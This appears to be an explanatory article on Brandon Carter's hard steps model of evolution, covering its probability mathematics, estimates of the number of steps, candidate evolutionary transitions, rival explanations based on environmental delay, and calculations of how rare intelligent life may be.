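# The hard steps model of evolution and what it implies about intelligence

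## Setting up the model and counting the steps

The hard steps model is a statistical account of why intelligent life appeared on Earth when it did. In this model, the route from lifeless chemistry to a species like ours passed through a few evolutionary changes, each very unlikely to happen while the planet remained habitable. These changes are called hard steps, or sometimes critical steps. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983. Astronomers, Earth scientists and economists have since used it to estimate the number of steps, to guess which events in the history of life they might be, and to argue that intelligent life is rare in the universe. The estimated number depends mainly on how long intelligence took to appear and how much longer the Earth will stay habitable.

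### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from two durations whose closeness he thought others had neglected. The Sun can burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years (10 Gyr), and evolution took about 4 Gyr to produce a scientific civilisation. Carter gave the second figure only to within a few tens of per cent, and Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) restate it as 5 Gyr in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans therefore appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life. Carter found this odd because the two durations have unrelated causes. A star's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear burning, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation, selection and the complexity of living things. One duration might have been a thousand times the other, but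 they differ only by a factor of about two.

He then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet like ours that stayed habitable forever. Biologists cannot calculate this average. It could be much shorter than the star's lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

If the expected time for intelligence to evolve were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence should have appeared when the Earth was young, and Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay. If the two times were roughly equal, the date would fit, but only because two unrelated quantities happened to match. Carter set this possibility aside unless strong evidence turned up against both alternatives. That left an expected time far longer than the Sun's lifetime. This seems at first to fit worst of all, because if intelligence normally takes a trillion years to evolve, it is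 surprising to find it here after five billion.

Carter's answer was an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers could arise. He illustrated the general idea with a barn that is losing wheat. Someone sets a trap to learn whether mice or rats are to blame, and catches a mouse. This is not evidence against rats, because the trap was too small to catch one. Similarly, finding life on Earth is not evidence of how common life is, because the first planet we looked at had to be one with life.

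The same reasoning applies to the date at which intelligence appeared. If intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, most planets never produce observers. On the few that do, intelligence must evolve before the star dies, but it will seldom evolve very early, because that is even less likely than evolving at all. Observers should therefore expect to find that a sizeable part of their star's life has passed, as we do. Carter concluded that the expected time is much longer than the Sun's lifetime and that civilisations like ours are "exceedingly rare", though he granted that an argument from probability could not be conclusive.

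Critics have disputed each part of Carter's argument. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, object to his dismissal of the case in which the two timescales match, and ask how many orders of magnitude "about equal" covers. The question has some merit, because the probability of a match depends on the range chosen. If the expected time could be anything from a million years to a billion billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the band within a factor of two of 10 Gyr holds about a twentieth of the probability, while the band within a factor of ten holds a sixth. The date at which intelligence appeared on Earth fits a matching timescale well, so Carter's dismissal rests on a judgement about what was plausible beforehand.

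The astrophysicist Mario Livio challenged a premise that Carter took as obvious, that the time evolution takes is independent of the star's lifetime. He used a simple model of the Earth's atmosphere to show that the two could be linked. According to Ćirković and colleagues, ultraviolet light damages nucleic acids and proteins, so life on land may have to wait for an ozone layer. The time this layer takes to form could depend on the star's ultraviolet output and hence on its mass, which also determines the star's lifetime. Livio (2018), in *How Special Is the Solar System?*, presents the model only as proof that Carter *could* be wrong. It falls well short of showing that the link is strong enough to make the two times agree.

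Mills and colleagues revive the short wait that Carter rejected by offering a reason for delay that he could not think of. For most of its history, the Earth's surface may have been unfit for complex cells, animals or humans. Evolution would then have had to wait for the environment, and none of its steps need have been improbable. This is the most serious rival to the hard steps model because it explains the same late date without luck. The calculations that follow assume Carter is right that there were hard steps, and estimate how many to expect.

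### The model

The habitable window, T, is the whole period, past and future, in which the planet can support the life in question. In the model, n hard steps must happen in a fixed order. Once step i becomes possible, it has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per billion years, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ billion years. A step is hard if that wait is much longer than T. Easier steps can be left out of the calculation because they happen almost at once by comparison.

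Now pick n dates in increasing order and ask how likely it is that each step happens within a short interval dt of its own date. Since a hard step will almost certainly not have happened earlier, the answer is very nearly λ₁λ₂…λₙ(dt)ⁿ, whichever dates one picks. To get the chance of finishing by time t, add this up over all the ways of placing n ordered dates between 0 and t. Unordered dates would fill a volume of tⁿ, and only one ordering in n! is the right one. Hence:

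P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Observers exist only where the chain finished within the window, so the relevant quantity is the chance of finishing by t *given* that it finished by T. Dividing the formula at t by the formula at T gives:

P(all n steps by time t, given success) = (t/T)ⁿ

The rates and the factor n! have cancelled. Carter originally used a cruder version in which the steps shared one rate and could come in any order, but it gives the same power of t.

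This cumulative chance differs from the density, which is the chance per unit of time that intelligence arrives at a particular moment. The density is n tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ, the slope of the cumulative curve, so it has one fewer power of t. With a single hard step, the density is constant, and intelligence is as likely to arrive in one million-year stretch as in any other. With four hard steps, the density grows as the cube of the elapsed time.

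The dates of the earlier steps follow from the same reasoning. Since every set of ordered dates is equally likely, the steps on a successful planet behave like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T and then read from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 stretches, including the one after the last point, and all the stretches have the same average length, T/(n + 1). On average, then, the r-th step falls at rT/(n + 1), and the planet has T/(n + 1) left when intelligence appears. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, give the full density for the r-th step:

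n! / [(n − r)! (r − 1)!] × tʳ⁻¹ (T − t)ⁿ⁻ʳ / Tⁿ

The steps are evenly spaced only on average. With four steps in a 5.5 Gyr window, the mean gap is 1.1 Gyr, but the standard deviation is about 0.9 Gyr, so quite uneven gaps are compatible with the model.

If a planet has 5.5 Gyr to complete two hard steps with average waits of 50 and 500 Gyr, its chance of completing both is about 5.5² / (2 × 50 × 500), or roughly 1 in 1,650. On the planets that succeed, the steps fall on average near 1.8 and 3.7 Gyr. Those dates don't show that one step was ten times harder than the other. If both waits were ten times longer, success would drop to about 1 planet in 165,000, but the average dates would not change. Timing can therefore be evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) point out in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial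 biosphere* that intelligent life could be extremely rare even if it needed only one hard step.

We have only one inhabited planet on which to test the model, but its mathematics also applies to cancer. Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, notes that a standard account of cancer, in which a cell must undergo several unlikely mutations in succession, has the same form, and that researchers have tested it successfully against records of when cancers occur. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show that evolution meets the model's conditions, especially the assumption of constant rates. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, argued that allowing the rates to vary would hardly be worth the trouble, given how widely the dates scatter anyway. He is surely right about mild variation, but his argument doesn't cover a step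 that could not happen at all until the air held enough oxygen.

### How long the Earth has left

Turning the average arrival time around gives a rule for counting the steps. If intelligence arrived at time t, and the average for n steps is nT/(n + 1), then

n ≈ t / (T − t)

which is the time elapsed divided by the time left. Geologists know the time elapsed fairly well; it is somewhere between 4 and 5 Gyr. Nearly all the disagreement about n comes from the time left.

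In 1983 Carter took the window to be the Sun's whole hydrogen-burning life. About as much of that time lies ahead as behind, so the rule gives one step. He allowed one or two, but thought three or more increasingly hard to reconcile with so long a future. Under the cumulative formula, the chance of completing all the steps by the halfway point falls from one in four with two steps to one in eight with three and about one in a thousand with ten.

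Such a small number surprised Carter. He had expected a large one, because the fossil record had suggested to him a long series of advances, including the placenta. He considered two explanations. Many of the advances might have been unnecessary, because civilisation could have arisen by other routes, for instance in egg-laying animals. Or the climate might fail long before the Sun did, so that the true window was much shorter. Carter preferred the first explanation and called the second an ad hoc hypothesis, but later climate research has favoured the second.

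As the Sun ages, it grows brighter and warms the Earth. Silicate rocks then weather faster, which removes more carbon dioxide from the air. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated that in about 0.9 Gyr there would be too little carbon dioxide left for plants to grow. Watson (2008) therefore estimated in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* that the eukaryote biosphere would last about another billion years. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have nuclei, including all animals and plants, so the estimate is for complex life and doesn't cover bacteria. Watson compared this remaining time with the roughly 4 Gyr that life has already existed and arrived at a best guess of four hard steps, and fewer than ten in any case.

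Carter revised his own count on the same grounds. He now took the window to be about 6 Gyr, with five sixths of it gone, and found that four to eight steps would fit reasonably well. He favoured six if life began on Mars and reached the Earth on meteorites, and five if it began on Earth, since the planet's hot early period would then not count towards the window. He said two steps would be more likely if the Earth turned out to have 2 Gyr or more left.

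The right end date depends on what has to survive. Lingam and Loeb put the limit for complex organisms, including humans, at about 1 Gyr from now, and allow perhaps 2 Gyr for extremophiles, microbes that tolerate extreme conditions. With 4.5 Gyr elapsed, the shorter limit gives a count of 4.5 and the longer one about half that. The shorter limit seems more relevant to the evolution of intelligence, because a technological species could not arise on a planet that can support only heat-loving microbes.

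Complex life, too, may have more than a billion years left. Graham and colleagues modelled the future of land plants, on which nearly all large land animals depend. Earlier models mostly assumed that weathering speeds up sharply with temperature, but more recent measurements suggest a weaker response. With the weaker response, plants break down less rock as they decline, so carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises again for a while. The plants then have enough carbon dioxide to last until the heat kills them, 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr from now. Dividing 4.4 Gyr by the upper figure gives n ≈ 2.4, or two to three steps.

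That result depends on some generous assumptions. The model sets the lethal temperature at 65 °C, the highest that any land plant is known to survive, and the grass that survives it needs the help of a virus-infected fungus. With the usual limit of 50 °C, plants die out a few hundred million years sooner. Across all the weathering behaviour that the team considered possible, the time left ranges from about 0.5 to 1.86 Gyr. But plants may well evolve greater heat tolerance over so long a period. The study gives good reason to doubt that 1 Gyr is a firm figure, and so to doubt any count of hard steps that needs it to be firm.

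The count also depends on when the window opens. Lingam and Loeb open it 4.5 billion years ago. Earlier writers opened it 4 billion years ago, after a supposed heavy asteroid bombardment that may not have sterilised the planet, or even happened. This difference changes the count by about half a step. The count would change much more if the window for animals opened only when oxygen became plentiful, within roughly the last billion years. Carter considered this possibility, which would bring the count back to one or two because the window would then extend about a billion years on either side of the present. He rejected it, arguing that living things produced the oxygen and that its rise therefore belongs among the steps rather than the conditions for them.

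### What a single date can prove

Watson has argued that even one planet is informative. In the University of East Anglia's press release on his work, *Is there anybody out there?* (2008), he reasons that if we had evolved early in a long habitable period, we would suspect that intelligence comes easily, and that because we evolved late, we should suspect the opposite. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, objects in the Space.com report *Intelligence* that nobody can estimate the probability of life elsewhere from one example without fully understanding how evolution works. The density formula shows how much we can learn from a single date about a narrower question, the number of hard steps.

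If time is measured as a fraction x of the window, the density at x is n xⁿ⁻¹. At the date we observe, this is the likelihood of n, which is how strongly we would have expected that date if there were n steps. Only comparisons within a column of the table matter. The columns correspond roughly to Carter's original window, the longest future that Graham and colleagues found for land plants, and a future of about 1 Gyr.

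| Hard steps | Arrival at 0.5 of the window | Arrival at 0.7 | Arrival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 1.68 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 1.03 |

If we arrived 0.8 of the way through the window, four or five steps fit best, but they make that date only about twice as likely as a single step does, and twelve steps fit about as well as one. Someone who initially thought one step and four steps equally likely should now give four steps about a two-in-three chance. This is weak support for a figure that many papers quote as the model's estimate. Moving the arrival to 0.7, to allow for a longer-lived biosphere, makes three steps the best fit, but five fit only slightly worse, so the change does little to rule out the earlier estimates of four or five.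 It does count against large numbers of steps, since twelve steps make the new date about six times less likely than three do. Carter's halfway date gave a stronger result than either of these because it nearly ruled out long chains of steps, but he lost that result when the window shrank.

Waltham reached a similar conclusion with a conventional significance test. Assuming that intelligence emerged 4 Gyr into a 5 Gyr window, he could not exclude any number of steps from one to sixteen at the 5% level. He then added a second date, assuming that the origin of life was itself a hard step and had happened within 0.7 Gyr of the first liquid water. Three to six steps now fit best, but he still could not exclude twelve. With twelve steps, life would have an 81% chance of starting by its assumed date and intelligence a 7% chance of emerging by now, and neither probability is extreme enough to rule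 that number out. The result also depended on the inputs. With only 0.5 Gyr left in the window and life starting within 0.2 Gyr, the best fit rose to seven steps. With 1.5 Gyr left and the first evidence of life taken to be bacterial fossils 1.9 billion years old, the permitted range fell to between two and four. Waltham used four steps for the rest of his paper but described the number as "not well constrained".

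## Checking the count against the history of life

Since the date of our arrival is compatible with anything from one hard step to a dozen, researchers have looked for evidence in the dates of earlier events. If there were hard steps, biologists should be able to recognise them in the history of life, and their dates should be scattered across the habitable window as the model predicts. Testing this requires a list of candidate steps, and the result depends partly on how researchers choose them.

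### Choosing the candidates

Carter first suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in brain development as hard steps. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten candidates and three criteria. A hard step had to be essential to the evolution of an intelligent species. It had to have happened only once, because a change that has happened many times can't be very improbable. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps forty times. Biologists call an innovation that appears to have arisen only once an evolutionary singularity. A hard step also had to involve many genes, since such a trait would probably leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that lost it. Later authors added that the steps should be well spaced.

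Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists and took the five most popular candidates as their working list. The dates below, in billions of years ago (Ga), are approximate and are based on the earliest undisputed evidence, so each step could be older.

| Candidate | Date (Ga) | Lists that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.4 | 8 |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.4 | 5 |
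| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | 1.65 or 1.05 | 6 |
| Animals | 0.56 | 4 |
| Humans | 0.0003 | 8 |

Complex cells have two dates because the oldest fossils that look eukaryotic may belong to side branches that died out. The later date marks the first fossils from the group that includes all living eukaryotes. More contentious evidence would move other dates back too. Carbon isotopes may be evidence of life 3.7 billion years ago, and there are signs of brief rises in oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago.

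Hanson and Watson started instead from the major evolutionary transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed in 1995. A major transition is a change in how living things store and pass on information, or a merger after which formerly independent units can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. This definition doesn't require a transition to be improbable or to have led to humans. Under recent versions of it, Portuguese man o' war colonies and naked mole-rat societies count, though human evolution needed neither. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, without which humans could not exist, doesn't count. Mills and colleagues therefore call it a category error to use a list of major transitions as a list of hard steps.

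Two of the five popular candidates may not be unique. At least four groups besides animals, including land plants and fungi, evolved complex multicellular bodies. Unlike those groups, animals have cells that can swallow other cells, but nobody knows whether this made animals improbable or they simply filled the available niches first. Human intelligence is also hard to separate from the abilities of other species. Crows and octopuses use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. On the other hand, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Only one did, which is some evidence that the necessary combination of traits was unlikely.

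### The spacing test

*The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), illustrates the expected spacing with five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two easiest take about as long as usual. The other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, and 0.24 hours are left at the end. The hardest lock takes no longer than the one before it because the hour would usually have run out if it had.

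Evolution, unlike the locks, may have had several routes to intelligence. Hanson's later blog post *New Hard Steps Results* describes how the mathematician David Aldous extended the result to a branching tree of possible histories. At each fork, the first of several processes to succeed determines which way history goes. The result therefore doesn't require that only one route was possible, though Aldous also warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

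In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, another 1998 paper, Hanson argued that life's early appearance is weaker evidence that life starts easily than many scientists had thought. The palaeontologist Andrew Knoll, for example, in *The Precambrian Evolution of Terrestrial Life*, thought it suggested that the probability of life starting might be reasonably high under the right conditions. Hanson replied that on a planet that went on to produce observers, even a very improbable origin of life had to happen early enough to leave time for the other steps.

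Life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence for an easy origin if later evolution also required hard steps. If n hard steps all happen within a window of length T, the chance that the first happens within time t of the window opening is 1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ. Mills and colleagues estimate that life took between 0.2 and 0.8 Gyr to appear once the Earth was habitable. With five hard steps and 1 Gyr still to come, the chance of such an early start is between about 19% and 54%, even if life would normally take trillions of years to arise. An easy origin would make an early start almost certain, so the evidence still favours an easy origin, but only by a factor of roughly two to five.

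McCabe and Lucas (2010), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, tested seven of the major transitions against a window that opened 4 billion years ago and closes a billion years from now. For each transition, they calculated the probability that it would have happened by its estimated date. A probability near 50% meant that the transition happened when expected. The first three transitions, which led to bacteria, had probabilities of 25%, 10% and 3%, because all three fell within the first half billion years. Treating those three as a single step reduced the total to five, with probabilities from 27% to 70%. Watson had found the same improvement in 2008.

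McCabe and Lucas judged each model by the average distance of its scores from 50%, which is a questionable measure. If a model were true, random variation would spread its scores evenly between 0% and 100%, about 25 points from the middle on average. The seven-step scores average 32 points from the middle, which is not much further than expected. The five-step scores average only 14 points, closer than a true model would usually produce. The better evidence against seven steps is the 3% chance that three hard steps would all happen so early.

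Mills and colleagues found that the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 Gyr. The standard deviation is 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr, depending on which date they use for complex cells, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. They reject the model but accept that this pattern fits it and makes it more plausible.

Researchers chose the candidate steps partly for their spacing, and Watson's 2025 paper still lists good spacing as a requirement. Rejecting events that cluster together leaves a fairly even record whether or not the model is true. The record is also more even than the model predicts. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap should be about 85% of the mean, but for these candidates it is between 25% and 50%. If the dates were random, the longest of four gaps would be no more than twice the shortest about 3% of the time, and no more than three times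 the shortest about 10% of the time.

Hanson's own periods between major changes were less even, ranging from about 0.5 to 2 Gyr, so they looked more like the model's random gaps. After allowing for changes in the environment, he estimated seven to nine hard steps with a typical duration of 0.3 Gyr. He then predicted that the Earth would stay habitable for about another 0.3 Gyr. In most cases, climate models now predict that complex life can survive for at least another billion years. If the true average were 0.3 Gyr, the chance of more than 1 Gyr remaining would be only about 4%, which is evidence against so many steps.

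### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They therefore need to explain why the candidate steps look unique, and why humans arrived so late if none of the steps leading to them was improbable.

Some innovations may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones, so evidence of other origins has had longer to disappear. He also looked at innovations that had evolved repeatedly in more recent times, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to catch prey. Of the groups that had evolved one of these innovations and left fossils, between half and three quarters contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave nothing behind.

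The amoeba *Paulinella* is a living example. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor took into its cells more than a billion years ago. An ancestor of *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, and *Paulinella* now depends on that bacterium's descendants in much the same way. Biologists long thought that only the first of these events had happened. They know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, but more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* lineage had arisen and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised it as a second origin. Mills and colleagues suggest that some early fossils classed as eukaryotes may come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea, the two kinds of simple cell whose union produced complex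 cells.

*Paulinella* shows that an innovation can look unique when it isn't. But taking in a photosynthetic bacterium is not one of the five candidates, so this case isn't evidence that any of them happened more than once. Other lineages may have made one of those five innovations and then died out, but there is no direct evidence that any did.

The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented others from doing the same. The first organisms to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any that were starting to evolve the same ability. They also changed the atmosphere so much that life could probably not begin again from simple chemicals. This explanation has some support from bacteria, which independently evolved two ways to capture light, one using retinal and the other chlorophyll. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff concluded from mathematical models that the two systems use light in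 complementary ways, so neither can displace the other, but each can keep similar systems from becoming established. However, competition evidently doesn't always prevent a second success, since the ancestor of *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis in a world already full of algae.

Mills and colleagues explain the timing by changes in the environment. The air held almost no oxygen until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of the present level, and animals perhaps 0.1% to 1%, so neither could have arisen during roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people could not live for long with less than 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much only since about 400 million years ago, or for the last 9% of the Earth's history. Fire needs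 nearly 88% of the present level, so an industrial civilisation could not have arisen much earlier either.

This explains the lateness of humans well, but the other dates less well. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. A lack of oxygen cannot have delayed the origin of life or of photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis may have been delayed until the oceans cooled, since some evidence puts early seas above 70 °C, about the limit for photosynthetic bacteria. But many climate models give temperatures below 40 °C. If those models are right, something else, such as a shortage of land or fresh water, would have to explain the delay.

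Their explanation also requires that the rise of oxygen was likely. Carter had argued that this rise should count among the steps because living things made the oxygen. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen may have been bound to accumulate, whether within about 100,000 years or after hundreds of millions of years of slow changes in the Earth's crust and interior. They acknowledge that if this was unlikely, hard steps would remain, but in geology instead of biology. They say they have formulated a testable alternative to the hard steps model, not refuted it.

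Livio's proposed link between a star's ultraviolet light and the pace of evolution would explain Carter's coincidence more directly. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, Livio (1999) argued that, on simple assumptions, a star's lifetime and the time evolution takes might even be most likely to match. But in *Cosmology and Life* he still described Carter's argument as "not easily refutable". Mills and colleagues can explain why humans came late without a link to the star's lifetime, but then they have no particular reason to expect oxygen to take about as long to build up as the Earth stays habitable. They point out that nobody knows whether the Earth's oxygen rose at a typical speed.

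In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to their paper, Hanson (2025) grants that each change might have had to wait for the right environment, but asks why the gaps between changes would then be so similar to one another and to how long the Earth will remain habitable. The similarity among the gaps is a poor argument for hard steps, since the model predicts more variation. The match with the time left is harder to dismiss, though it is less close if land plants survive for another 1.86 Gyr, more than twice the average gap.

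### Adding delays to the model

Hard steps and environmental delays could both have happened. Watson includes both by adding periods after some steps during which the next step cannot occur. If these periods add up to Δ, the time available for the random waits is only T − Δ. The last of n steps would fall on average n/(n + 1) of the way through that shorter time. Adding the delays back gives an average date of

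(nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

Watson takes T = 5.7 Gyr and places humans 0.8 of the way through, at 4.56 Gyr. Without delays, four steps give exactly that date. With delays totalling 1.5 Gyr, two steps give an average of 4.3 Gyr and three give 4.65 Gyr, so the best fit is now between two and three. Rearranging the formula for an arrival at time t gives

n ≈ (t − Δ)/(T − t)

or about 2.7 steps in this case. Using the longest future that Graham and colleagues found for land plants would lower the count again, to between one and two.

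The 1.5 Gyr comes from two episodes. Photosynthesis began perhaps 0.5 Gyr before oxygen began to persist in the atmosphere, because volcanic gases and other chemicals used it up at first. Complex cells then appeared at least 1 Gyr before the upheavals that preceded the first large animals. Watson suggests that fungi and algae eventually colonised the land and sped up the weathering of rock. This would have removed carbon dioxide from the air and helped cause severe ice ages about 715 and 635 million years ago, which may in turn have spurred the evolution of animals. In his preferred account, the hard steps were photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

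He acknowledges doubts about whether complex cells were a hard step, since they appeared fairly soon after oxygen did and may have been a near-inevitable result of it. The second delay is also open to question, because if the origin of animals was a hard step, some of that billion years was a random wait and should not count towards Δ. Geologists could settle the number of steps this way only if they had independent evidence of how long the environment delayed the origin of animals.

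The formula also shows that the two sides are close. With Watson's figures, a total delay of about 3.4 Gyr would reduce the best fit to one hard step, and a delay of about 4.6 Gyr would leave none. The two sides therefore disagree about how long the environment delayed evolution.

Catastrophes could instead mean that counts based on even spacing are too low. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) modeled disasters that undo earlier steps, as well as evolutionary dead ends. They found that on successful planets the vulnerable steps happen quickly or in clusters, because they must be finished before the next setback. Several closely spaced changes, such as those that led to the first bacteria, could then all have been hard steps.

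### Looking for oxygen on other planets

Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that observations of planets around other stars could help show whether evolution had hard steps. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be very rare, even if simple life is common. Watson expects that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's but almost certainly none like today's. If there were no hard steps, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Mills and colleagues predict that a planet's age might determine which stage of the Earth's history its atmosphere resembles.

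Watson suggests that finding oxygen, or the ozone that forms from it, on another planet might refute the hard steps hypothesis. One such planet would not be enough, because the model allows for rare successes. If oxygen proved common, that would show only that photosynthesis was not a hard step. Complex cells and technological species could still be very improbable.

Oxygen can also build up without life. When ultraviolet light splits water vapour high in an atmosphere, the hydrogen can escape into space and leave the oxygen behind. Reactions between light, water and the mineral titania might also produce oxygen. Astronomers would therefore want to find methane as well. The two gases react with each other, so a planet with plenty of both must have something that keeps replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it observed Earth.

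A lack of oxygen would also be hard to interpret. On a planet with different rocks or more volcanic gas, chemical reactions might use up oxygen as fast as living things produced it. Astronomers would need to know how often this happens before they could treat the rarity of oxygen as evidence that photosynthesis rarely evolves.

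## Estimating how improbable the steps were

Counting the hard steps does not show how rare intelligence is, since their average dates do not depend on how hard they were. Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead fixed the list of steps and estimated how long each would normally take, allowing that some might be easy. They concluded that these times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. That conclusion depends on both the dates of the steps and which waiting times they considered possible beforehand.

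### From dates to waiting times

Their longest list has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. In the main calculation, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, and the steps followed 3.8, 1.8, 1.2 and 0 billion years ago. The observed waits are therefore 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. Another 1 billion years remain, so the window T is 5.2 billion years.

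As in Carter's model, each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. If its average wait is β, the likelihood of an observed wait t is e^(−t/β)/β. Multiplying these terms gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. But nobody could observe a sequence that failed to finish, so the team divided by the chance that all the steps finish in time:

corrected likelihood = [e^(−t₁/β₁)/β₁ × … × e^(−tₙ/βₙ)/βₙ] / P(all n steps by time T)

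When every wait is very long, the exponentials are close to 1 and the numerator becomes 1/(β₁β₂…βₙ). The denominator becomes Tⁿ/(n! β₁β₂…βₙ), by the earlier formula for hard steps. The βs cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ, and the likelihood never falls below this value however improbable the steps become.

A single step that took 1 Gyr in a 5.2 Gyr window illustrates the effect.

| Average wait (Gyr) | Likelihood before correction | Likelihood after correction |
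|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.19 |

The observed date is strong evidence against an average wait of 0.1 Gyr. After the correction, however, it favours a wait of 1 Gyr over one of ten billion Gyr by a factor of only two.

### What the team assumed beforehand

To turn likelihoods into probabilities, the team needed a prior, meaning how plausible each waiting time was before anyone looked at the dates. They chose a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability, from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ Gyr. The lower bound is about five minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. They then calculated the total probability of the combinations of waiting times that gave the Earth a reasonable chance of producing intelligence. The published probabilities, before and after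 using the dates, are as follows.

| Steps | Chance above 1%: before | After | Chance above 10⁻¹²: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (life, intelligence) | 0.42 | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 3 (adding complex cells) | 0.27 | 0.0022 | 0.51 | 0.059 |
| 4 (adding sex) | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.39 | 0.014 |

These thresholds appear to be mislabelled. With two steps and a maximum wait of 10¹⁰ Gyr for each, the lowest possible chance of success is about 10⁻¹⁹. All the probability should therefore lie above 10⁻²⁴, another threshold in the published table, but the table gives 0.94 before accounting for the dates and 0.68 after. The prior weights fit powers of e (about 2.718) instead of powers of 10. If the thresholds are powers of e, "1%" means about 14%, and "10⁻¹²" means about six in a million.

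A rough recalculation with the thresholds as labelled lowers the four-step weight on a chance above 1% from about 0.22 to 0.001, and the weight on a chance above 10⁻¹² from about 0.79 to 0.17. Intelligence still looks rare, but the case for extreme rarity is weaker. The probability that the chance is below 10⁻¹² falls from nearly 99% to about 83% with four steps, and is about 60% with three.

Even these figures depend on the maximum wait assumed. The dates nearly rule out very short waits but barely change the relative probabilities of long ones. The probability for each step's wait is therefore spread fairly evenly across the orders of magnitude between about 1 Gyr and the maximum. With a maximum of 10¹⁰ Gyr, a typical wait is around 10⁵ Gyr. Raising the maximum to 10²⁰ Gyr would raise the typical wait to around 10¹⁰ Gyr, without any new evidence.

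Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any upper bound is disputable, so they also asked how low it would have to be to change their conclusion. For three steps, they report that it must fall to about 40 Gyr before even 10% of the weight lies on a better than 10% chance of intelligence. This table seems to have the same labelling problem, and the correct figure is probably a little over 250 Gyr. Even with that bound, a sceptic would have to be confident that none of the steps normally takes more than about fifty times as long as the Earth stays habitable.

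The team argue that such confidence is unjustified. If a step requires one particular combination of N two-way choices, the chance of finding it in a single random trial is 2⁻ᴺ, which shrinks rapidly as N grows. Their example is a protein with 300 units, which could fold in more than 10²⁸⁵ ways. The origin of complex cells may also have been improbable. An ancestor had to take in a bacterium, apparently without the machinery that complex cells now use to swallow things, and then survive the damage that the bacterium's genes did to its own genes. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) also finds formidable obstacles to assembling the information needed for a first cell in the time available.

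The protein example also shows how misleading such numbers can be. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily. There was no natural selection before life began, so the argument for very long waits is strongest for the origin of life. It is weaker for language, which some researchers think evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

The choice of steps also affects the estimate, because under this prior each added step lowers the expected chance of intelligence even before its date is considered. This list includes sexual reproduction, which is not among the five candidates that Mills and colleagues found to be most popular.

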